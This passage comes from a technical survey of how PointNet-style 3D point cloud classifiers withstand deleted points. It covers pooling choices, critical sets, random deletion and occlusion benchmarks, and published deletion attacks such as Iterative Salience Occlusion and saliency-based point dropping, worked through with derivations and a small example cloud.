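The median depends on the middle of the sorted list of values, and deleting k points moves that middle by at most k/2 places. If many points have similar values, the median hardly changes. It can stay exactly constant when a ReLU layer has set most values of a feature to zero. For example, if 700 of 1,024 values are zero, the median is still zero after any 375 deletions. However, a feature with a median of zero gives little information about the object.

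Mode pooling outputs the most common value of each feature. The histogram version by Mukhaimar and colleagues divides the range from −10 to 10 into 70 bins and selects the fullest one. Although the paper does not state this, if the fullest bin has L more points than any other, deleting fewer than L points cannot change the selection, even if those points would be critical under max pooling. The whole vector is guaranteed to stay the same if the number of deleted points is less than the smallest L among the features.

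With bins of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, each feature of the six-point cloud has four values in the lowest bin and at most two in any other, so deleting any single point doesn't change the result. But the result is 1–3 for all three features, and the high values that distinguished a, c and e are lost. This illustrates why a very stable pooling may be less accurate. On clean ModelNet40 data, Mukhaimar and colleagues measured 87% accuracy with max pooling and 84% with histogram pooling.

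Sorting-based pooling keeps more information than max pooling. FSPool sorts the values of each feature from largest to smallest, multiplies each by a learned weight for its rank, and adds up the results. Max pooling is the special case in which the first rank has a weight of one and all other ranks have zero. Deleting a point moves every lower value up one rank, so with general weights most deletions change the output.

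If a pooling layer uses only the top r values of each feature, the proof of Theorem 2 still works with r points per feature instead of one, so some set of at most rK points is enough to preserve the output. This is again a derivation, not a published theorem. For r = 2 in the six-point cloud, the top two values come from a and b for the first feature, c and d for the second, and d and e for the third, so only f can be deleted.

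### Experiments on different poolings

Mukhaimar and colleagues compared pooling layers directly by training PointNets with each one on full ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points, then removing between 50% and 90% of the test points at random. Max pooling did best until about 70% of the points were missing. Beyond that, truncated-quadratic pooling did best. It is designed to find a value close to as many points as possible while limiting the influence of distant ones. They did not test deletions chosen to cause errors.

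Liu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Local Aggregation Operators in Point Cloud Analysis*, seem at first to contradict this. They used the same deep network to compare five operators that combine a point's features with those of its neighbours. They trained each version on clean data from PartNet, a collection of 26,671 object models, to label the part each point belongs to. When they removed points from the test data, four operators performed about equally well, and a baseline called MaxPool was clearly less robust.

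The baseline's name is misleading. The baseline takes the maximum of the neighbours' features but ignores their positions relative to the central point, while the other four operators all use those positions. One of the four, a point-wise network, also takes a maximum, so the baseline's weakness is more likely to come from the missing positions than from max pooling. The experiment also tests pooling within small neighbourhoods for labelling parts, so it provides little evidence about the single global pooling in PointNet.

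Other evidence concerns how many points support a prediction. In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, Tan and Kotthaus (2021) trained four versions of PointNet, each with a different pooling layer. They gave each point a share of the class score using integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. They measured how unequal the shares were with the Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0 if all are equal to nearly 1 if one point has the whole score. They also tried to change the predicted class by moving a single point.

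| Pooling | Accuracy | Points with a positive share | Gini coefficient | Success of moving one point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 87.1% | 397 | 0.91 | 98.7% |
| Average | 83.8% | 719 | 0.53 | 44.8% |
| Median | 74.5% | 548 | 0.57 | 0.9% |
| Sum | 76.7% | 868 | 0.49 | 16.7% |

Max pooling bases the prediction on the fewest points, and Tan and Kotthaus suggest that using more points makes a network more robust. Median pooling does not fit this pattern well, because it relies on fewer points than average or sum pooling but resists the attack best. Tan and Kotthaus attribute this to the median's insensitivity to extreme values.

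The attack moves points instead of deleting them. It can move a point far from the object, where some features may take values that no original point has, and max pooling passes those values to the head. Deleting a point can only lower a feature's maximum to the runner-up value, and integrated gradients do not measure that value. In the six-point cloud, point a supplies the whole first feature, yet deleting it lowers that feature only from 9 to 8. The high concentration under max pooling is a reason to suspect that a few deletions could do serious damage, but the 98.7% success rate does not measure that damage.

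The same limit applies to the experiments by Sun and colleagues on adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs that an attack has altered to cause errors. Their attack could shift every point by up to 0.05 along each axis, in clouds whose coordinates range from −1 to 1, but did not delete any points. They trained PointNet this way with several pooling layers, then tested it against a stronger version of the same attack.

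| Pooling | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Attention (basic version) | 73.5% | 22.1% |
| FSPool (sorting) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| DeepSym (sorting) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Sun and colleagues designed DeepSym, which applies a small neural network to each sorted list of values. They attribute the poor result of max pooling to its training signal, which reaches only the point with the largest value for each feature. The other 1,023 points contribute nothing to that feature's update. Sorting-based pooling spreads the signal over many points.

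Median pooling has the worst result in this table and the best in Tan and Kotthaus's. Their attack moves a single point a long way, which barely affects a median, while the attack in this table moves all the points slightly, which can shift the values around the median. Since the ranking of poolings can reverse between two ways of moving points, neither ranking reliably predicts how the poolings compare when points are deleted.

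## Why random deletion does little harm

Qi and colleagues trained the basic PointNet on full ModelNet40 clouds and deleted points only at test time. Deleting half of the 1,024 points lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points when they chose the remaining points at random, and by 2.4 percentage points when they used farthest-point sampling.

Qi and colleagues also compared PointNet with VoxNet, a network that divides space into 32 × 32 × 32 cells and records which cells contain a point. Randomly deleting half of the points cut VoxNet's accuracy from 86.3% to 46.0%, while PointNet lost 3.7 percentage points in this test. They attributed PointNet's smaller loss to its critical set.

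The comparison with VoxNet is weak evidence for that explanation because the two networks also receive different inputs. In such a fine grid, most of the 1,024 points probably occupy separate cells, so deleting half of them would empty nearly half of the filled cells. VoxNet could therefore do much worse than PointNet even if critical sets had no effect on robustness. A better test is to check how often a random deletion leaves the critical set intact.

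### The chance of missing every critical point

Suppose that m of a cloud's n points are critical and that a random deletion removes d points. The first deleted point is non-critical with probability (n − m)/n. If it is, the next is non-critical with probability (n − m − 1)/(n − 1), and so on. The chance that the deletion misses the whole critical set is the product

$$P = \prod_{i=0}^{d-1} \frac{n-m-i}{n-i}.$$

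This calculation is not in the PointNet paper, but it uses measured sizes of critical sets. If 475 of 2,048 points are critical, the probability that one randomly deleted point is non-critical is 1,573/2,048 ≈ 0.768. The probability that every deleted point is non-critical falls to about 0.071 after ten deletions and about 0.005 after twenty.

| Points deleted at random | 475 of 2,048 critical | 429 of 1,024 critical |
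| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77% | 58% |
| 3 | 45% | 20% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.002% |

Three random deletions are more likely than not to remove at least one critical point. If half the points are deleted at random, each critical point survives with probability 1/2, and the chance that all $m$ critical points survive is below $2^{-m}$. For $m = 429$, that is less than $10^{-129}$. Even a cloud with only 20 critical points would keep them all less than once in a million trials.

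Theorem 2 therefore almost never applies in the test that Qi and colleagues used it to explain. A typical cloud in that test lost about half of its critical points, which changed its global feature (barring ties). The predicted class usually stayed correct anyway, so something other than exact invariance must have preserved it.

### Runner-up values close to the maximum

When a critical point is deleted, each feature it supplied drops to the highest value among the remaining points. The predicted class stays the same if these drops are too small to overcome the margin. Under random deletion the drops are likely to be small, although the argument below is a derivation and not a published result.

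If half of the points are deleted at random, the highest value of a given feature survives with probability 1/2. The second-highest value becomes the new maximum with probability of about 1/4, and the third-highest with probability of about 1/8. The chance of losing all ten of the highest values is below 1/1,024, so in a network with 1,024 features, fewer than one feature on average falls below its original tenth-highest value.

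Those high-ranking values often come from points close to the winner. The per-point network h is continuous, so nearby points have similar features. If 1,024 points lie at random on a sphere of radius 1, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.055, and deleting half the points increases it to only about 0.078. A deleted winner is therefore likely to have a surviving neighbour with almost the same value. Training probably helps too, because Qi and colleagues shifted the training points by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, which encourages the network to ignore small differences in position.

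The smaller drop in accuracy under farthest-point sampling fits this account, since evenly spread points leave no large gaps. But that method also tends to keep an object's extremities, which are often critical points, so the result doesn't clearly support one explanation over the other.

There are 15 ways to delete two points from the six-point cloud. Only three leave the critical set {a, c, e} intact, but 13 leave "chair" with the highest score. Deleting a, c and e together gives u = (8, 6, 6), and "chair" still leads by 1.

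Dovrat and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on a real network. They deleted each cloud's entire critical set, and accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Barring ties, this deletion lowers every feature, whereas randomly deleting half the points leaves about half of the features at their original maximum. If the class depended on the exact maxima, accuracy should have collapsed. Some objects may have moved from a wrong class to the right one, so more predictions could have changed than the net loss suggests, but the result is still the strongest evidence that the remaining points are good substitutes.

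The same study trained a network called S-NET to choose a small sample of points that PointNet would still classify correctly. With 32 points, PointNet's accuracy was 34.2 percentage points higher on S-NET's samples than on those from farthest-point sampling. Yet S-NET's samples included no more of the critical set than random samples did, and they changed the global feature by about as much. Dovrat and colleagues attribute this to the global feature having 1,024 numbers, far more than a network needs to tell 40 classes apart, so many different global features lead to the same class. Close runner-up values therefore explain only part of why random deletion does little harm. The head must also tolerate the changes that remain, and some changes affect its output much more than others of the same size.

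If a near neighbour usually takes over when the point supplying a feature's maximum is deleted, the deletion should affect the feature much as moving that point a short distance would. Networks that tolerate small random shifts should then also tolerate random deletion. The benchmark by Ren and colleagues partly supports this. They divided each network's total error by that of DGCNN, the graph-based network described earlier. PointNet's ratio was 0.64 for shifted points and 0.50 for randomly deleted points, the lowest on both tests among the nine existing architectures they compared. The two tolerances are only loosely related, however, since PCT, a network with self-attention, came second on random deletion with 0.53 but had a mediocre 0.87 on shifted points.

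### Very sparse clouds

As more points are deleted, the values that replace the deleted maxima get lower. When 512 of 1,024 points remain, a feature's highest surviving value has an average rank of 2 among the original 1,024 values. When 64 remain, the average rank is about 16, and the typical spacing between points is four times that of the full cloud. Almost every feature is then lower than on the full cloud, so the head receives a global feature unlike those it was trained on.

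Much of the accuracy lost on sparse clouds comes from training the network only on full ones. The basic PointNet, trained on full clouds, scored 49.4% on 64 points chosen by farthest-point sampling and 16.3% on 16 points. When Dovrat and colleagues trained the full PointNet on clouds of the same reduced size, it reached 86.1% with 64 points and 76.7% with 16. The basic and full versions differ by only about two percentage points on full clouds, so the sparse clouds must still have contained most of the information needed to classify them.

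Restoring points can also do harm. A PointNet trained on 32 points per object scored 82.2% on clouds of that size but only 46.6% on clouds of 1,024 points, even though the full clouds describe the objects better. Extra points tend to raise the maxima, and the score may have dropped because the head had learned from lower ones. Changes in the alignment matrices may also have contributed.

More recent work also points to training. *A Robust Point Cloud Analysis Framework Inspired By Primary Visual Cortex* (June 2026) tested its network, DC-CCNN++, on ModelNet40 clouds of 128 points. The new network differs from its predecessor, DC-CCNN, in three ways, and the paper also tested each change separately:

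| Version | Accuracy with 128 points |
| --- | --- |
| DC-CCNN | 60.3% |
| With average pooling added to max pooling | 62.7% |
| With features rescaled according to the whole cloud | 62.9% |
| With training on progressively more disturbed clouds | 90.6% |
| With all three changes (DC-CCNN++) | 89.5% |

The training schedule alone did slightly better than the complete system, while the change to the pooling barely helped. The first tenth of training uses clean or almost clean clouds. The disturbances then increase until 40% of the way through training and stay at full strength after that, though some clouds are still left clean. One disturbance keeps a random subset of points and duplicates some of them to restore the original number, so the network trains on the kind of sparse input used in the test.

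A change in architecture can also preserve accuracy on sparse clouds. In the November 2026 tests by Ben Jmaa and Chaieb, the four standard networks deteriorated most sharply below about 160 points, but the PointNet++ with larger groups scored 90.1% with only 64 points, without training on sparse clouds. This network groups points within a radius of 0.8, which is large for an object that fits in a sphere of radius 1. Each group would cover about 16% of that sphere's surface and contain about ten of 64 random points. A local maximum would therefore have several possible substitutes, although Ben Jmaa and Chaieb attribute the result more generally to the wider context that each group covers.

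### Losing a whole region

In the six-point cloud, deleting either of two pairs, out of 15 possible, makes "chair" lose its lead. Deleting a and b removes the two highest values of the first feature, 9 and 8, leaving a maximum of 3. The global feature becomes (3, 7, 8), whose sum of 18 is too low for "chair". Deleting d and e removes the two highest values of the third feature and leaves "chair" tied at 19. Deleting either pair does more harm than deleting all three critical points, because it removes a feature's maximum together with its second-highest value.

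Losing a region has the same effect on a larger scale. Random deletion rarely removes all the points around a winner, but a hole in the surface removes the winner and its nearest substitutes at once. Suppose half of the points on a sphere of radius 1 are deleted. If they are chosen at random, a deleted point's nearest remaining neighbour is about 0.08 away on average. If they make up the far half of the sphere, as seen by a distant camera, that neighbour can be as far as 1.41 away.

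Real scanners often lose points in this way. Kamal and colleagues note that a sensor captures only a projection of the scene, and that gaps remain common even when software combines several views.

PointNet's advantage disappears when regions are missing. In the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, it made half as many errors as DGCNN under random deletion but 7% more when clusters of neighbouring points were missing. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ModelNet40-C, a benchmark that includes more severe losses. Its occlusion test uses the original CAD models to determine which surfaces are visible from a given direction, and its lidar test adds the line pattern of a laser scanner. The accuracies below are calculated from the paper's error rates.

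| Test | PointNet | Average of six networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean data | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| Lower density in some clusters | 88.4% | 86.1% |
| Some clusters cut out | 88.0% | 85.6% |
| Occlusion | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| Simulated lidar | 45.1% | 28.4% |

Small holes lowered PointNet's accuracy by less than three percentage points, but occlusion roughly halved it. PointNet still did better than average on all four tests with missing or thinned points, despite being the least accurate of the six networks on clean data. The paper attributes this to PointNet's lack of local features, which makes it less sensitive to local changes in density. This explanation is plausible for thinned clusters and small holes, but being less sensitive to local changes does not make up for the loss of an entire side.

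Training on incomplete objects also helps with these losses, but less than with sparse clouds. Chowdhury and colleagues retrained ten architectures on rotated, noisy and occluded copies of the training objects, adding a penalty when a copy's features differed from those of the original. Mean accuracy on their 10-class version of ModelNet40-C rose from 43.4% to 53.9% under occlusion and from 36.4% to 49.8% under simulated lidar. Training on the same copies without the penalty produced similar gains, so most of the improvement came from training on incomplete objects. PointNet's average over all 15 types of corruption rose from 66.3% to 76.6%, the largest improvement among the ten architectures.

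The benefit of such training can also depend on the network. Ren and colleagues deformed pairs of objects, joined part of one to part of the other, and trained networks on the combined objects, keeping the test corruptions out of training. This cut DGCNN's error on missing clusters by more than 40% but left PointNet's almost unchanged.

The June 2026 paper tested the same networks on sparse and occluded clouds, using both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, a collection of real indoor scans:

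| Network | ModelNet40, 128 points | ModelNet40, strongest occlusion | ScanObjectNN, 128 points | ScanObjectNN, strongest occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointMLP | 37.8% | 47.8% | 39.7% | 50.5% |
| DC-CCNN | 60.3% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 63.9% |
| DC-CCNN++ | 89.5% | 60.7% | 78.5% | 72.8% |

On ModelNet40, DC-CCNN++ improved on its predecessor by 29 percentage points with sparse clouds but by only 9 under the strongest occlusion. It scored 92.4% at the second-strongest level, so nearly all of its loss in accuracy came between those two levels. The paper does not define its occlusion scale, so it is unclear how much of the surface was missing at either level.

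## Attacks that search the critical set

Unlike random faults or occlusion, an attacker with access to the network can see which points supply the global feature, delete some of them, and check which points replace them. Wicker and Kwiatkowska's algorithm uses this approach to look for the smallest deletion that changes the class. It tries only critical points at each step, because deleting any other single point has no effect on a basic PointNet.

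However, Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020) note in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* that finding the fewest points to move is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Finding the fewest points to delete is also NP-hard, by an argument that does not come from these papers. Suppose each point stands for a person and each feature for a friendship, with a value of 1 at the two friends and 0 at everyone else. Max pooling keeps a feature at 1 until both friends are deleted. Suppose also that the head adds up the features and changes the class once k(k − 1)/2 of them have dropped to zero. Then k deletions are enough only if the k people are all friends with one another, and finding such a group is a well-known NP-hard problem. The features of a trained PointNet are less arbitrary than this, so its smallest deletions may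 be easier to find.

### Iterative Salience Occlusion

Wicker and Kwiatkowska call their algorithm Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO). It starts with the full cloud and its predicted class y, then works as follows:

1. Compute the critical set of the current cloud.
2. Rank the critical points by importance, using an order that the search has not tried before.
3. Go through them in that order. Delete each point unless this would raise the network's confidence in y, and stop as soon as the class changes.
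4. Go through all the deleted points and restore each one if the class is still different from y with that point back in the cloud.
5. If the class has changed, start again from the full cloud to look for a smaller deletion. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the points that remain.

The classifier labels the six-point cloud "chair" as long as the three pooled values add up to more than 19. Deleting any or all of the points in the first critical set, {a, c, e}, leaves the sum at 20 or more, so an attack that computed the critical set once and deleted only those points would fail.

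ISO computes the critical set again for the remaining points b, d and f. It is now {b, d}, because b has the largest first feature and d has the largest second and third. Suppose ISO deletes b first. The sum drops to 14 and the class changes, but only after four deletions, so ISO tries to restore the deleted points:

| Point to restore | Sum if restored | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 21 | "Chair" would win again, so a stays deleted |
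| c | 15 | ISO restores c |
| e | 18 | ISO restores e |
| b | 23 | "Chair" would win again, so b stays deleted |

The final deletion is {a, b}, one of the two pairs whose removal makes "chair" lose its lead. No single deletion lowers the sum below 22, so the minimum is two deletions and the deletion radius is 1.

Deleting point b alone doesn't change the sum, because b is not critical at the start. Deleting a alone lowers the sum by 1, but deleting both lowers it by 6. In *Less Is More*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier attacks on small numbers of points for treating each point's effect as independent. Their attack moves points, but the example shows that joint effects matter for deletion too.

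### Results on PointNet and VoxNet

Wicker and Kwiatkowska trained PointNet and VoxNet on ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and objects from KITTI, a collection of sensor recordings from a car in city traffic. For KITTI, they cut 5,000 objects out of the lidar scans and labelled each as a car, a truck or something else. They then attacked 200 test objects per network. They limited ISO to 2 seconds per object on ModelNet10 and 5 seconds on ModelNet40. For comparison, they deleted points in a random order until the network misclassified the object.

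PointNet's accuracy fell as follows:

| Dataset | Deletion | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelNet10 | Random | 86.1% | 84.0% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 60.2% |
| ModelNet10 | ISO | 86.1% | 27% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| ModelNet40 | Random | 82.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% | 74.3% | 35.9% |
| ModelNet40 | ISO | 82.5% | 17.9% | 4.1% | 0% | 0% |
| KITTI | Random | 73.0% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 68.5% | 40.5% |
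| KITTI | ISO | 73.0% | 49.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |

With a quarter of the points missing on ModelNet40, accuracy was 61.5 percentage points lower under ISO than under random deletion. A sample of 200 objects has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points around 18%, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The paper's best-known result, a drop to 0% accuracy after deleting at most 6.5% of the input, is for VoxNet on ModelNet40. PointNet still classified 4.1% of the ModelNet40 objects correctly with half of the points deleted. The paper states that ISO reduced every model's accuracy to below 10% when it could delete half of the data, but the paper's table gives 37.5% for PointNet on KITTI.

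Individual objects can fail much sooner. For the man in the winter coat, losing 1.6% of the points was enough. PointNet classified a car correctly with 94% confidence, but labeled it a sofa after Wicker and Kwiatkowska deleted 26 points. When they deleted points at random, the network didn't misclassify the same car until 1,905 were gone. These examples are hand-picked, and the paper doesn't report how many deletions a typical object needed.

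ISO reduced accuracy far more by deleting a quarter of each cloud than Dovrat and colleagues did by deleting the whole critical set at once, even though that set was larger. The two teams trained different networks, but the difference is probably mainly because ISO also deletes points that become critical after earlier deletions. Wicker and Kwiatkowska attribute PointNet's remaining accuracy at 25% deletion to new points becoming critical as others are removed.

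They also suggest that a small critical set leads directly to ISO's success, because the attack has fewer points to consider. They don't test this, since they never compare PointNets with critical sets of different sizes. The comparison with VoxNet doesn't test it either. Every occupied cell has some influence in VoxNet, so they simply defined its critical set as the most influential 25% of the input. In the six-point cloud, the size of the critical set matters less than the gap between the second- and third-highest values, which is 5 for the first feature.

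ISO's approach had a much lower success rate in a later test by Tang and colleagues, who used it as a baseline. They reported that it changed PointNet's prediction for 21.7% of ModelNet40 objects, with about 50 points modified on average, and DGCNN's for 8.9%. They describe the baseline as point removal with the original settings, but they don't say how long each search ran or how often it recomputed the critical set, so it's hard to tell whether their networks were more robust or their search was weaker. Kim and colleagues also report results for the same selection rule, but they moved or added points instead of deleting them as Wicker and Kwiatkowska had.

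### What a failed search means

An ISO run that reaches its time limit gives no lower bound on the deletion radius. For the 17.9% of ModelNet40 objects that survived 25% deletion, ISO found no harmful deletion of up to 512 points within five seconds. A harmful deletion, perhaps a very small one, may still exist in an order that ISO did not test. The true worst-case accuracy at 25% deletion is therefore at most 17.9% on this sample, and it could be zero.

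The same applies to comparisons between datasets. PointNet was more accurate under attack on KITTI than on ModelNet40. This could be because three broad classes are harder to confuse than 40 narrow ones or because the search worked less well on lidar data, but accuracy under attack doesn't show which.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska nevertheless call ISO a verification approach, meaning one that finds the smallest harmful deletion or proves that none exists. They base this on a theorem that assumes unlimited search time, so even if the theorem were correct, it would not cover their timed experiments.

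### Finding critical points without seeing inside the network

Wicker and Kwiatkowska prove two theorems about ISO. According to one, a black-box attacker, who can run the network but cannot see its weights or internal values, can still find PointNet's critical set if all the weights in the head are non-zero. The attacker deletes each point in turn and checks whether the output changes. Wicker and Kwiatkowska assume without proof that any change in the global feature u also changes the output.

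Even when the weights are non-zero, deleting a critical point may not change the output, because the ReLU units that Qi and colleagues use can give the same output after u changes. Suppose the head passes the six-point cloud's global feature through a single unit, ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 30). The sum is 24, so the unit outputs zero. Deleting the critical point a lowers the sum to 23 and the unit still outputs zero, so the attacker would conclude that a is not critical. The output also stays the same if a deletion lowers two features by the same amount and the head uses only their difference.

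In a basic PointNet, the output depends only on the max-pooled vector u, so any point whose deletion changes the output must be critical. A black-box attacker who uses this test can still miss critical points whose deletion leaves the output unchanged. A missed point can matter later, because once it is deleted, another point may supply the maximum in its place, and deleting that point may change the output.

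Such misses may be rare, since a real head has hundreds of units and a change in u will usually affect some of them. On KITTI, the black-box version of ISO reduced PointNet's accuracy by exactly as much as the white-box version at 25%, 50% and 75% deletion. The black-box version took 24.3 seconds per object on average, compared with 5.1 seconds for the white-box version. It needs a separate run of the network for each point, whereas the white-box version can get the whole critical set from one run.

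Wicker and Kwiatkowska's critical set depends only on u, so a point can be critical even if the network becomes more confident without it. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, instead write that ISO treats a point as critical if dropping it makes a wrong label more likely. This conflates the critical set with the confidence rule in step 3.

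### Whether ISO always finds the smallest deletion

Wicker and Kwiatkowska's other theorem states that ISO finds the smallest set of points whose deletion changes the predicted class if it tries every order of the critical points. A cloud with 475 critical points has more than 10^1066 orders in the first round alone, so nobody could finish the search.

The printed algorithm also has some small errors. Its main loop runs while a condition g is true, but the theorem makes g true only after the search has tried every order, so the loop would never start. The algorithm also does not save the smallest deletion before a restart, although Wicker and Kwiatkowska mention that one could add this. These errors are easy to correct, but two other problems would remain even with unlimited time. The counterexamples below do not come from the literature.

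The confidence rule can prevent ISO from finding a harmful deletion. Suppose a network uses only the first feature of the six-point cloud. It gives "chair" a score of 24 − 2|u₁ − 8|, which a ReLU head can compute, and gives the other class a constant 19. On the full cloud, u₁ is 9 and "chair" scores 22. Only a is critical. Deleting it lowers u₁ to 8 but raises the score to 24, so ISO always keeps a, and b never becomes critical. But deleting both a and b lowers u₁ to 3 and the score to 14, which changes the class.

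Ties can leave ISO with nothing to delete. If we change the score for "chair" to u₁ + 15 and add the earlier point g, which ties with a on the first feature, neither a nor g is critical under Wicker and Kwiatkowska's definition. The critical set is then empty, but deleting a, b and g together would lower the score to 18 and change the class.

A modified search would avoid both problems by choosing one winner per feature, as Qi and colleagues do, recomputing the critical set after every deletion, and allowing deletions that raise confidence. This search can reach a smallest class-changing deletion D by deleting the points of D one at a time, because at every stage at least one of the remaining points of D must be in the current critical set. If none were, then by PointNet's Theorem 2, deleting all of them would have no effect, so the points already deleted would have changed the class by themselves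 and D would not be the smallest. A search that tries every current critical point at every stage must therefore find D. Running it to a fixed depth would also give a certificate, and a later section examines how much computation this takes.

### Point detachment

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, developed another attack based on critical points, which they call point detachment. Instead of testing each deletion on the network, it estimates the damage in advance. For each feature j, let $\Delta_j$ be the gap between the largest value and the runner-up, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of the true class's output with respect to the largest value. The importance of point i is

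$$I_i = \sum_{j \,:\, i \text{ supplies feature } j} g_j \, \Delta_j .$$

The gap is how far the feature would drop if point i were deleted, and the gradient converts that drop into an estimated loss for the true class. Non-critical points have an importance of zero. Counting how many features a point supplies would ignore both the gap and the gradient. *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (Zheng, 2019) compared this strategy, among others, with gradient-based scores.

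The attack deletes the point with the highest importance, recomputes every score, and repeats until it has deleted a set number of points. In the six-point cloud, with the score for "chair" as the output, all the gradients are 1. Points a and c have an importance of 1, and e has an importance of 2, so the attack deletes e. Point d then supplies the third feature with a value of 6, and the next-highest value is 3, so d has an importance of 3 and the attack deletes it next. "Chair" is now tied at 19, and it loses only after a third deletion, of c. Deleting a and b would have made it lose after two. The importance of a is only 1 because b is a close substitute, and the formula does not account for the further drop from 8 to 3 when b is also deleted.

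Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on a PointNet with alignment networks, using the ModelNet40 test set with 1,024 points per cloud:

| Points deleted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.2% |
| 8 | 87.5% |
| 20 | 83.9% |
| 40 | 78.9% |
| 100 | 69.3% |
| 200 | 67.6% |

Deleting the same numbers of points at random barely changed accuracy, so the choice of points matters. But the attack is much weaker than ISO, which reduced accuracy to 17.9% by deleting a quarter of each cloud, only slightly more than 200 of 1,024 points. The difference in density probably doesn't explain the gap, because a sparser cloud should have fewer close substitutes for each deleted point and be easier to attack.

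ISO's advantage may come from checking each deletion on the real network and trying several orders. Point detachment relies on a local estimate, which also ignores how a deletion changes the alignment matrices. Its second hundred deletions lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, possibly because the gradients of a very confident network are close to zero and no longer rank the points well. After all 200 deletions, the PointNet still classified two-thirds of objects correctly. ISO's results are a reason to doubt that it would do as well against a better choice of 200 points, although they come from a different network.

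Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect attacked clouds by repeatedly adding small random shifts to a cloud and measuring how much the class probabilities varied, assuming that attacked clouds give less stable results. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 10% of correctly classified normal clouds, they detected 88.7% of clouds with 20 deleted points and 77.6% of those with 40. They also designed an attack to evade this defence, but it moves points, so they did not test whether an attacker could choose deletions that go undetected.

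## Attacks that drop points by gradient saliency

Point detachment depends on knowing which point supplies each pooled feature, so it works only on networks built like PointNet. Zheng proposed a saliency score that works for any classifier with gradients, including PointNet++ and DGCNN. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if a given point were removed. The loss L is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class.

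Deleting a point x from the cloud S changes the loss by L(S \ {x}) − L(S). Computing this exactly takes one run of the network per point. A gradient gives estimates for all points at once, because a single backward pass computes how the loss changes with a small change in each coordinate.

### From deletion to movement

Deletion has no gradient, since a point is either in the cloud or not. Zheng therefore moves the point towards the centre of the cloud instead of deleting it. Zheng reasons that the outer points describe the shape, while a point at the centre is in the same place for every object and so gives little information about the class. The centre c has the median x, y and z coordinates of the cloud, which a few outliers barely affect.

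Let $r_i$ be the distance of point $x_i$ from c. The derivative of the loss in the outward direction is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \nabla_{x_i} L \cdot \frac{x_i - c}{r_i},$$

so moving the point inwards by a small distance δ changes the loss by $-\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\,\delta$. Zheng then measures the distance on another scale, $\rho_i = r_i^{-\alpha}$ with α > 0, which grows as the point moves inwards. By the chain rule,

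$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \rho_i} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^{1+\alpha}.$$

The factor 1/α is the same for every point and doesn't affect the ranking. Without it, the saliency score is

$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^{1+\alpha}.$$

The main experiments use α = 1. With α = 0, the score is $-\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i$, which is how much the loss would rise if the point moved to the centre and the loss changed at a constant rate along the way, though Zheng does not give this interpretation. Setting α = 1 multiplies this score by the distance $r_i$ again, which gives extra weight to outlying points. For example, if two points at distances 1 and 0.5 both have a derivative of −0.2, the estimated rises are 0.2 and 0.1, but the α = 1 scores are 0.2 and 0.05.

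Zheng tested the substitution on thousands of pairs of clouds. One cloud in each pair lacked 100 of its 1,024 points, and the other had those 100 points moved to the centre. PointNet gave both clouds the same class in more than 95% of pairs, whether the points were chosen at random, by farthest-point selection or by saliency. The saliency result is the most informative, because deleting 100 random points rarely changes the class anyway.

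For a basic PointNet, the upper-bound shape explains this agreement (this is a derivation, not a published result). Let T be the set of points that stay in place. Moving the other points to the centre c gives the network T plus copies of c. By Theorem 2, the scores are exactly those of T if c lies in N_T, the upper-bound shape of T. With 924 points still on the surface, few features are likely to be larger at c than their maximum over T.

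The test compares complete moves to the centre, but the gradient describes only the first small step. As the point moves further, another point may take over a feature that the moving point supplied, or the moving point may raise a feature that it didn't supply before. The 95% figure therefore supports only part of the approximation.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InfoCons*, also doubt that the centre is neutral, and argue that assuming it is biases the score towards points in the corners of an object. PointNet classified a cloud with all 1,024 points in one position as a guitar, with 99.2% confidence. This result is compatible with Zheng's test, since a hundred points at the centre may have no effect when hundreds of surface points have larger features.

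### Dropping five points at a time

The attack repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every remaining point.
2. Recompute the centre and each point's distance from it.
3. Calculate the saliency scores.
4. Delete the five points with the highest scores.

Deleting 200 points this way takes 40 rounds. Zheng elsewhere recommends 20 rounds of ten points each, and several later studies use that setting. The attack stops after a fixed number of deletions, while Iterative Salience Occlusion searches for the smallest set of points whose deletion is harmful.

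According to the algorithm listing, the attack damages the network by deleting the points with the lowest scores, but according to the text, it deletes those with the highest. The derivation supports the text, because a high positive score means that the loss should rise as the point moves inwards.

Recomputing the scores matters because most points initially have a score of zero. For a basic PointNet without ties, the chain rule gives

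$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{j \,:\, i \text{ supplies feature } j} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j(x_i)}{\partial r_i}.$$
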